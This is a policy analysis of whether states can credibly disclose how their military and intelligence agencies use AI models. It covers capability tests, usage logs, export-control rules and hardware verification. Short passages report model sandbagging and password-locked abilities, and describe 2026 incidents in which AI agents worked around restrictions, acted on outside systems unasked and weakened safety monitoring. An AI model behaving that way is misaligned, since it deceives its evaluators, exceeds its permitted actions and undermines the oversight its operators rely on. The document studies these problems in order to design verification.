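Capability tests can show that a model is able to do something, but a poor score is weak evidence that it isn't. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued in 2025 that the science of capability evaluation was underdeveloped, and that researchers did not know how much a model's performance would improve with later changes such as fine-tuning or better tools. The problem may be growing. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)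 report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A state that wanted to look weak could also hide what its models can do. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test, as an open problem in evaluation. They also mention password-locked models, which hide an ability until someone enters the right phrase. Testers can sometimes bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning a model, but developers are working on models that resist fine-tuning to prevent misuse, and this could also stop testers from finding those abilities. These problems matter more between rivals than between a company and its regulator, because a rival can't demand to test the model again later.

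Pretraining loss has similar problems. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so other developers can't reproduce the figures or compare their own models directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also consider it easy to game. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

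Unreleased models leave a larger gap. Anthropic's charts in December included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rival that had carefully tested every Claude model on sale would have underestimated the company. The disclosure narrowed the gap, but it was voluntary. Even an invited evaluator may be able to publish little. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Pachocki also hesitated before publishing OpenAI's figures because they would help competitors, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*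 (2026). A government would presumably be even more cautious with a military rival.

The most important objection to capability disclosure as a means of reassurance is that even on a perfect test, a high score would not reveal intent. Model A's score for long-term planning would be the same whether the navy was using it to prepare a campaign or to get spare parts delivered on time. Disclosing a model's capability reassures a rival when the model is not very capable, but the models of states at the frontier usually will be.

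### Combining capability with use

Some people who favour measuring capability or computing power would also disclose something about use. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that not all computing power contributes equally to a model's capabilities. It suggests adding broader evaluations and focusing on the applications of AI or the organisations behind it. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose how they divide their computing power, how much AI research is done by AI itself, and how well people oversee AI agents. Evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside Anthropic and check the figures.

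Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the most detailed plan. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of work, the user, the model and the data. It would then publish the share of computing power that went to each type of work. In their example, a company racing ahead uses 66% of its computing power for research into new capabilities, while one that has agreed to slow down uses 20% for that research and 51% for serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

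The plan was designed to slow companies down, and a rival state would need finer categories to be reassured. A hospital and an intelligence agency both count as customers, so the published shares would look the same if one replaced the other. The log behind those shares would record who the user was, which is the part a state would be least willing to show.

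## The case that neither kind of disclosure reassures

Sceptics think a state has good reason not to show a rival that log. They draw on research into why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Most of this research concerns treaties, whereas a declaration of use need not limit anything. But a rival has to check a declaration before believing it, and so faces the same problems as an arms inspector. Civilian and military activity may look alike, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell them apart may learn other secrets.

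### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe built a theory on these two problems and tested it on 24 weapons technologies, from artillery to satellites.

The first problem depends on distinguishability, which has four parts: how different the civilian and military versions of a technology look, how far their development diverges, whether states deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. For example, a warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. When the versions are hard to tell apart, a rival needs more information to detect cheating.

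The second problem depends on integration, which Vaynman and Volpe judge by how many uses a technology has and how easily it spreads to new ones. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones might also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement: checking takes little access and reveals little. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Examples: warships, aircraft |
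| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects: states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects, the "dead zone": checking takes a lot of access and reveals too much. Examples: cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could see the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

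The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions because American officials were confident they could recognise a weapon in orbit. This became harder in the 1970s as spacecraft became more versatile, because one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many more tasks. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American space systems.

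Vaynman and Volpe count 29 episodes, because some technologies changed cells. By their own coding, 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. But only five of the 29 are in the dead zone. They also treat technology as one influence among several and set aside the balance of power and domestic politics.

### Where general-purpose AI belongs

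Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its code, and that showing the code might expose other military systems and commercial products that depend on it.

This is a prediction, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies in the study, which left out technologies that only support or improve weapons. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone too. But they warn that counting such cases would exaggerate the theory's success, because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies.

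Hickey agrees that general-purpose models are highly integrated, but his distinguishability ratings vary too much for one label to fit all of AI. The label "dead zone" fits office work in a data centre much better than it fits an armed drone.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also doubt that states could control AI in general, but they make an exception for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that building it would require enormous data centres that stand out from civilian ones, and that no economy would yet depend on it. They concede that more efficient algorithms could make such a project harder to spot, which matters more now that Anthropic has trained frontier models with under 10^26 operations. The companies with the strongest models also sell to both hospitals and armed forces, so their data centres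 are hardly separate from the rest of the economy.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the computing power behind frontier models between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is easy to see, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

### When proof costs too much

The transparency-security trade-off comes from Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, state B might secretly arm and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. Let p be the chance that A detects an attempt within a given period. The deal has to meet two requirements:

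- **Transparency:** p must be high enough that B would lose by cheating. Call this minimum p₁.
- **Security:** p must be low enough that A has not learned so much about B's forces that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. Call this maximum p₂.

A deal that lets state A inspect state B is possible only if some level of access gives A a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter B, but is not so great that A would exploit it. If B would cheat unless it faced a 70% chance of detection, but A would exploit any access that gave it more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating, no level of access works.

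The minimum p₁ comes from B's calculation. In slightly simplified notation, B keeps the deal if

δ[q + p(1 − q)]S ≥ δqG − k

Here q is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, G is what B gains by succeeding instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and A can use this value to reward B. The factor δ, just under 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its arming is discovered. The right side is the net gain from cheating.

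Some invented numbers show why speed matters. Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of quick success, A needs to detect about 33% of attempts. If the chance is 20%, A needs to detect about 88%. An operator who can move a model to military work in an afternoon has a high chance of quick success, so A would need to detect a large share of attempts.

Without the security requirement, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can reveal more until A is satisfied. The obstacle is that A can't credibly promise not to use what it learns.

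Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. The United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A state that refused to open its AI records might look equally guilty, even if the records showed nothing wrong.

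Disclosure can also reveal weakness. Between the world wars Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

But partial disclosure is sometimes enough. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower access. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Both governments accepted this, although the Americans knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes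 that checking mechanisms built into AI hardware could ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy in a similar way.

Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, an independent monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. It would work only if both sides trusted the monitor to be impartial and to keep spies out.

### What records of use would give away

The navy in the sample declaration could safely tell a rival that 400 supply officers use Model A, but the records that would prove it are more dangerous to share. Requests for spare parts would show which ships could not sail, and a sudden rise in requests might show that the fleet was preparing to leave port. The records would also show how heavily the navy depended on Company B's cloud, and so what to attack first. An intelligence agency's records would be more dangerous still, because its questions would reveal its targets.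 Even with the questions removed, the list of users would identify the agencies, and the timestamps would show when they were busy.

Daley similarly warns that an inspector who monitored AI chips to check the size of a training run might also learn which facilities support national-security work, where the bottlenecks are and how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power.

A capability test usually reveals less than a disclosure of use, because the tester writes the questions and so the answers contain no record of the state's operations. But a test of a secret military model can reveal more. Showing that the model can find mobile missile launchers, for example, would reveal more than stating that 50 analysts use it. Yearly totals for each class of user would reveal much less than a full log of use, but they would be much harder for a rival to check, so the safest disclosures of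 use are likely to be the least convincing.

AI may make some checks easier. Hickey expects models to combine evidence from satellites and many kinds of sensor, so a state faking its activity would have to fool all of them at once. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that satellite images, supply-chain records and studies of power infrastructure could partly replace inspections of sensitive sites. These methods could help find undeclared chips, but they could not show whether a query came from a doctor or an intelligence analyst.

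The two studies Vaynman co-wrote differ on how much improved monitoring helps. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile limits of the 1970s, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between space rockets and missiles. If the second explanation is right, better sensors may do little to reassure rivals about AI while its civilian and military uses still look the same.

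Daley adds that better monitoring can also make spying easier. Even summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store them to analyse with stronger models later. A state that feared this would share less. Its rival would then become less certain and ask for more, which would increase the state's fear. Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", designing each check so that the evidence of compliance is separate from everything else and the inspected state can see what the inspector collected and kept. He says it is conjecture whether this could work against a hostile government.

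### Promises about the future

A rival that knew exactly how a state was using AI today would still have to guess how that state would use it later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme version of this problem, in which the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. The paper describes two difficulties. In a "power shift", the state becomes much stronger and faces far fewer constraints, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide. In a "type shift", its aims change, because new leaders take over or because dominance becomes more tempting as it comes within reach.

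A state can give private assurances whatever its intentions, so they prove little. Spending money to show good faith may not help either. An aggressive state would spend just as much, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is strong enough to attack. It could also use its AI exactly as declared for years, then break the declaration once it had the advantage.

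Patell and Guest do not think this makes reassurance hopeless. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that Washington would use it to destroy anyone. In that case, the rival needs only enough reassurance to decide against a preventive war, and perhaps only until it catches up. Several weak measures together might provide that, and regular diplomacy would help show whether aims were changing. More speculatively, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could let countries make irrevocable and credible commitments. Its example is a commitment to retaliate, so such commitments would make threats as well as promises more believable.

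Trachtenberg argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that the problem is political. He thinks the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to change it, so they don't share an interest in stability. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that states with hostile aims can still reach a deal if monitoring would catch cheating in time. Trachtenberg's objection is therefore strongest where monitoring is weak, as it is for most uses of general-purpose AI.

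Katzke and Futerman argue that even hostile states could share an interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect. But a government that expected a lasting military advantage from racing alone might value that outcome at more than 10, and would then race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

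### Limits on behaviour and weapons

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. States would monitor the effects of actions rather than try to establish who possesses what. For example, they might agree not to interfere with one another's early-warning satellites. The rule would apply whether a person or an AI planned the interference, and nobody would have to inspect a model. But the victim can respond only after the damage is done. It may also not know whom to blame because, as Hickey notes, attackers can often hide their part in cyber operations.

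Limits on weapons platforms, which Hickey favours, could apply before anyone suffers harm. States could restrict the number of armed drones or where they may operate, and inspectors could check either limit without knowing which AI model the drones used. Katzke and Futerman would likewise cover military drones and automated cyber weapons in separate agreements, because they consider a treaty on all AI development infeasible.

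Neither approach needs records of use, but they miss most of what AI does in an office. The navy's declaration forbids using Model A to choose targets, but a rival that saw only the strike could not tell whether an officer or the model had chosen the target.

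## Whether logs and customer records can show who uses a model and for what

Company B might be able to tell who uses Model A and for what. In the sample declaration, it runs the model in its own cloud, so it would normally have a record of what the officers asked and what the model answered. Harack and colleagues point out that one state cannot reliably see the details of another's computing from outside. The provider's records are therefore the most direct way to link the work in a data centre to the person using it and their purpose.

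### What each record proves

| Record | Evidence about the user | Evidence about the purpose | Who could most easily falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity | Who registered, or whom an employer registered | Very little | The user, or the employer that issues the logins |
| Contract | The legal customer | What the customer may do | Customer and provider together |
| Billing | Who paid, and for how much use | Little beyond the scale | A customer that pays through a front company |
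| System instructions | Which application sent the request | The task the operator set | The operator, who writes them |
| Requests and answers | Hints, such as jargon and file names | The best direct evidence | A user who disguises the task |
| Tool calls | Which systems the user could reach | What the model read or changed | The operator, who builds and names the tools |

Account identity is weaker evidence of who is using a model than it looks, because large customers usually manage their own logins. Company B identifies an account as a supply officer's because the navy's staff directory lists it that way, so the evidence for the state's declaration comes from the state itself. Even if the directory is accurate, an intelligence analyst could borrow the officer's password.

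Even a genuine contract can prove little, because it sets out the permitted uses and the customer may use the model in other ways. Bills are harder to fake without detection because banks keep matching records. Bills also show the scale of use, so if the navy's bill rose tenfold while it still declared 400 users, a rival would have good reason to ask why.

System instructions are the standing text that an operator places before every conversation, such as "summarise the attached stock report". They show what the operator set the model up to do, but a user could attach a different kind of report. The requests and answers would usually reveal the difference, for example between a summary of a patient's blood tests and a summary of intercepted radio traffic. But a careful user could hide the purpose by replacing names with codes, or by splitting a military task into pieces that each look like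 ordinary office work.

Tool calls are the model's requests to other software, for example to search a database, run code or send a message. Logs of these calls can be checked against the declaration's line about connected systems, since queries to the supply database fit the declared use and a query to a radar feed does not. But the operator chooses the tools' labels, so a tool called "stock lookup" could query a targeting database, and the navy holds the records that would expose this.

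A forger would have to keep all these records consistent, which is difficult over several years. But a government can order a company under its control to keep a second, false set of records. As a safeguard, the provider could give the verifier a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. This would reveal later edits, but not entries that were false from the start. To confirm that the log matches what the chips ran, the verifier would need evidence from the hardware, which could come from a device like the tamper-proof add-on for AI chips that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

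### Where the provider has no records

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines, and the developer receives no log. The developer usually receives no log either when a provider installs a model on the customer's premises. The customer may keep excellent records, but a rival state would have to trust the customer to hand them over. Classified networks may have logs that only people with security clearances can read.

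A developer may know little about the customers who use its model through another company, even if it knows that company well. Many companies buy access to a model and build their own product on it, and others sell access through their own cloud. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which the provider does not retain their requests and answers. The provider still knows from billing how much they used the model, but it cannot look up later what they used it for.

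These gaps matter more for reassurance than their share of total use suggests, because a state that wanted to hide something would do it there.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

A large provider handles millions of conversations each day, too many for people to read, and customers would object if anyone tried, so developers use AI models to sort them. *Clio*, a 2024 paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes Anthropic's method. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its subject, then groups summaries with similar numbers. Claude writes a title for each group. The system discards groups that are too small, since they might identify someone, and a final automated check looks for any remaining private details. Analysts see the titles and sizes of the groups.

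The researchers tested the method on about 20,000 invented conversations of known subject, and it identified the subject with 94% accuracy. This result is encouraging, but the invented users were not trying to hide what they were doing. Anthropic also found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts' prompts were suspiciously alike. A verifier could likewise look for undeclared use by comparing accounts as well as reading individual requests.

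*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, describes how OpenAI classified users' messages with a fixed set of questions. Software first removed personal information from each message. A model then labelled the message, for example by choosing its topic from a list and judging whether it was probably part of paid work. The researchers checked the labels against human judgements on a public set of chatbot conversations, and nobody on the team read the users' messages. Fixed questions suit a declaration because a checker could ask whether each request fits the declared purpose, though grouping similar messages is better at finding uses that nobody thought to ask about.

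OpenAI's sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, looking for information or writing, and only 4.2% was for programming. The study covered consumer accounts and left out business and education plans, users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, and deleted conversations.

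Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 used a million Claude app conversations and a million API records from November 2025. The API is the connection through which other companies' software uses the model. Claude classified each conversation and record by task and by whether it was for work, coursework or personal use. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up about a third of the app conversations and nearly half of the API traffic. The sample did not include customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud.

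These studies show that a developer can describe what a huge number of users do with a model without exposing any of them. But they have serious weaknesses as reassurance for a rival state. They leave out many of the institutional customers that a rival would most want to know about, and their privacy protections make rare uses harder to detect. If 50 intelligence analysts used a service with hundreds of millions of users, the rule against reporting small groups could remove them from the results. The developer could lower the minimum group size for a foreign verifier, but that would expose other small groups, such as patients with a rare disease. The companies also chose the samples and ran the analysis themselves, whereas a rival would want to choose its own sample.

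### How many requests a verifier would have to check

Random checks can find even rare uses, provided the checker recognises them. Let f be the share of logged requests that are undeclared uses, r the share of those that a checker recognises on seeing them, and n the number of requests that the verifier picks at random. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − rf)ⁿ

Suppose 0.1% of requests are undeclared and the verifier recognises every one it checks. Each check then has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 5,000 checks in a row find nothing is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so the verifier has about a 99% chance of finding at least one undeclared request.

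| Undeclared share of logged requests | Share the checker recognises | Requests checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 5,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5,000 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 92,000 | 99% |
| 0.001% | 100% | 5,000 | 5% |
| Never logged | Any | Any number | 0% |

A poor checker can compensate by reviewing a larger sample of the log, which is affordable if the checker is an AI model. But even checking the whole log won't find requests that were never recorded. A state that wants to hide how it uses a model therefore gains more by keeping requests out of the log than by disguising them.

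False alarms are another difficulty. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests, 5,000 checks produce about 50 false alarms. If undeclared use makes up 0.1% of requests, the sample contains only about five real cases, so even if the checker caught all five, about ten in every eleven alarms would be false. A checker that recognised only 5% of real cases would usually find none of the five, but would still raise about 50 false alarms. Someone has to investigate each alarm and may need to read the navy's records to do so, which is the exposure the state wanted to avoid.

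The formula also requires the verifier to choose at random. If Company B picks the 5,000 requests, or knows in advance which ones the verifier will pick, the result means nothing. The provider would have to commit to the log's contents, for example with a daily fingerprint, before the verifier chooses.

Examining accounts can work better than sampling requests, because undeclared uses probably come from a few accounts rather than being spread evenly among all users. If the users are 400 supply officers, a verifier could examine every account. It could compare their working hours, the tools they used and the number of requests they made, then look closely at any unusual accounts.

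### The US chip rule as a live test

Checks on customers and their purposes already exist. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced American chips to supply computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers chips rather than finished models, and it is meant to deny computing power to a rival, not to reassure one. But it requires data centres to establish who is really using their machines, and anyone declaring how a model is used would have to establish the same thing first.

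The rule closes a gap in earlier controls. The United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power abroad from chips it could not buy. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by 황 (2026) in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, a Korean news article.

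Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the licence requirement by refusing to investigate.

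Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. An operator that bought its chips for permitted customers must get a licence before later giving Chinese companies access to more than that amount. A customer might still rent a smaller amount at each of several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training one large model but less so for running many copies of a finished one.

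Most of these conditions concern the user, but one exemption depends on purpose. It covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The bureau exempts them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". An ownership check can't show whether the exemption applies. ByteDance, for example, runs recommenders for its video apps and also trains general-purpose models, so an operator that knew who owned its customer would still need evidence of what the chips were doing. 황 reported before publication that the draft would require checks on both the identity and the purpose of data-centre users. The final rule's summary describes due diligence mainly in terms of ownership, which operators can at least look up.

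The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports them. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Washington can trust these reports because it can punish an American company that lies, but Beijing could not punish that company, so an arrangement between rivals could not rely on the same trust.

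An earlier rule comes closer to a disclosure of users between rivals. Since January 2026 the United States has reviewed case by case applications to sell China some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, on conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security lists of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Chinese companies that want the chips therefore have to accept that Washington will learn who will use them, and the disclosure goes only one way.

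### Early evidence on compliance

It is too soon to know how well the November rule works. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Before the rule was published, Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad, according to three unnamed people in a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny summarised in *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to affected companies (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). Data centre operators there will have to audit clients' ownership to rule out shell companies.

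The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to establish who uses a service and for what. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 over possible export violations. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The inspectors had the seller's records, access to the site and the local government's help, which is more than a rival state could usually expect.

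Seventeen months later, the United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised uses or users. It did not say in the notice that a diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) observes. The New York Times had reported that a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba, according to Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. If so, a visitor could have counted every chip in the right place, under the right owner's name, without learning who was using them.

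A nervous rival would want an answer in much less than seventeen months, but the delay does not prove that the inspection failed. Investigators may hold evidence that they have not published, and renting computing power to Chinese companies was widely thought to be legal at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

Penalties may do more than inspections to make companies co-operate. Tan reports that Malaysia is advising its data-centre operators not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. Malaysia has a strong reason to help, because under the US rule countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Some people still take the risk. According to the joint statement, 17 defendants have been charged in six investigations into alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, and Garekar reports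 that Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Two nuclear-armed rivals have much less power to punish each other for a false customer list.

### When an agent does something nobody declared

This assumes that the operator knows what its model is doing, which is less certain with an agent, a model that carries out a long task by choosing its own steps. The navy might tell an agent to find out why a delivery of spare parts is late. If the supplier's website blocks the agent's queries, the agent might look for a way round the block, and the navy would then be responsible for an intrusion into another organisation's computers that no officer had ordered.

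Incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 describe how their agents worked around restrictions and took actions on outside systems that nobody had requested. Some of the affected organisations learned of this only months later. OpenAI also described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. These incidents are a small part of what agents do, but they show that an operator can make a false declaration without knowing it.

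If an agent deployed as a logistics assistant broke into another system, the contract, the bill and the system instructions would still describe a logistics assistant. The tool calls would show the intrusion, if the agent had not interfered with the logging and somebody checked them in time. A declaration that covers agents would therefore need to list their purpose, the systems they can reach and the actions they may take without approval. The state would also need to report departures from the declaration quickly, because a rival that found the intrusion first would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

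## Whether hardware evidence can confirm a declared workload

A log that looks honest may still not match what the chips did. Company B could leave a job out of the log, or record a different model's answers under Model A's name. Engineers therefore want evidence from the hardware, which should be harder for a state to forge than records it writes itself.

### Four things to establish

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues split each of the verifier's two tasks, checking declared work and looking for undeclared work, into two parts:

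- **Accuracy:** the declared work happened as declared. If the navy says that version 4 of Model A wrote a summary, no other model wrote it.
- **Compliance:** the declared work follows the rules. For example, the model passed a required test, or the requests stayed within permitted subjects.
- **No side jobs:** the declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- **No hidden sites:** the state has no large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that it left out of its declaration.

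A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever part of the arrangement is hardest to check. Perfect monitoring of Company B's data centre would achieve little if the navy could run a second copy of Model A somewhere else. Inspectors could look for hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory until their destruction. Satellite images would also help, although a state could build underground or underwater. Most of the methods below work only at sites the verifier already knows about.

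Hardware checks work best on large jobs. Baker and colleagues had in mind thousands of advanced chips running for several months, the scale needed to build a frontier model. Serving 400 supply officers would take far fewer chips, and serving 50 intelligence analysts fewer still. Baker and colleagues think security features in the chips, or devices that record network traffic, might be precise enough to cover small jobs. Sensors that measure electrical power probably would not be, because a small job could fall within their margin of error. Missing small jobs is a bigger problem for declarations of use than for limits on training, since a rival may care a great deal about a use that needs very little computing power.

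Baker and colleagues propose also gathering evidence from people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. They expected that the technical methods could still be circumvented until engineers had done much more work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so many people would have to keep quiet about a secret project of that size. But switching Model A from stock reports to intelligence reports might involve only a few officers, all used to keeping secrets.

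### The record of a single answer

Harack and colleagues describe what a state would have to record to prove how it had run a model. Their scheme begins with an inference plan, which states in advance how the model will run. The plan can include a fingerprint of the model's weights, like the one that could protect a daily log. It can also identify the chips, list permitted subjects, cap the computing power per request and set different rules for different classes of user. The navy's plan might put version 4 of Model A on certain chips, allow questions about stock and repairs, and forbid questions about targets.

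A shorter plan is enough for simpler rules. If two states agreed to run only models that have passed a safety test, the plan would need to include only the model's fingerprint and the identity of the chips.

An inference transcript then records what happened. A full transcript covers the whole exchange, while a minimal one contains the model's fingerprint, the input, the output and some details such as the time. Proof of inference is evidence that the model produced the recorded output from the recorded input. A verifier with the plan, the transcript and enough computing power can obtain this proof by rerunning the request.

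There are two alternatives to a re-run. The chip can sign a statement about its own work, which is fast but less robust, or the operator can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that only the signature was fast enough to use on every request. They suggest checking a random sample with the slower methods.

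None of this establishes who sent the request, because the plan still relies on ordinary logins to tell supply officers from intelligence analysts.

### One request through a monitored data centre

Suppose a supply officer asks Model A which ships are short of fuel pumps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that could record this request without revealing it to a rival.

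The request reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway inside decrypts it. It then passes through a network tap, a device that copies or inspects traffic on a cable. Every cable between the AI chips and the outside world must run through one. The tap overwrites spare fields in the message's addressing information and forwards messages at fixed intervals, so that nobody can hide a signal in the fields or the timing. It also calculates a hash of the content, a fingerprint like the one for the model's weights. The same content always gives the same hash, but in practice nobody can reconstruct the content from it. The request continues to the chips, and Model A's answer leaves by the same route and gets its own hash.

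The rival receives only the hashes. Company B keeps the request and the answer for as long as the agreement requires. Later, the rival picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. Company B can't then substitute a more innocent request, because its hash would not match the one the rival already has.

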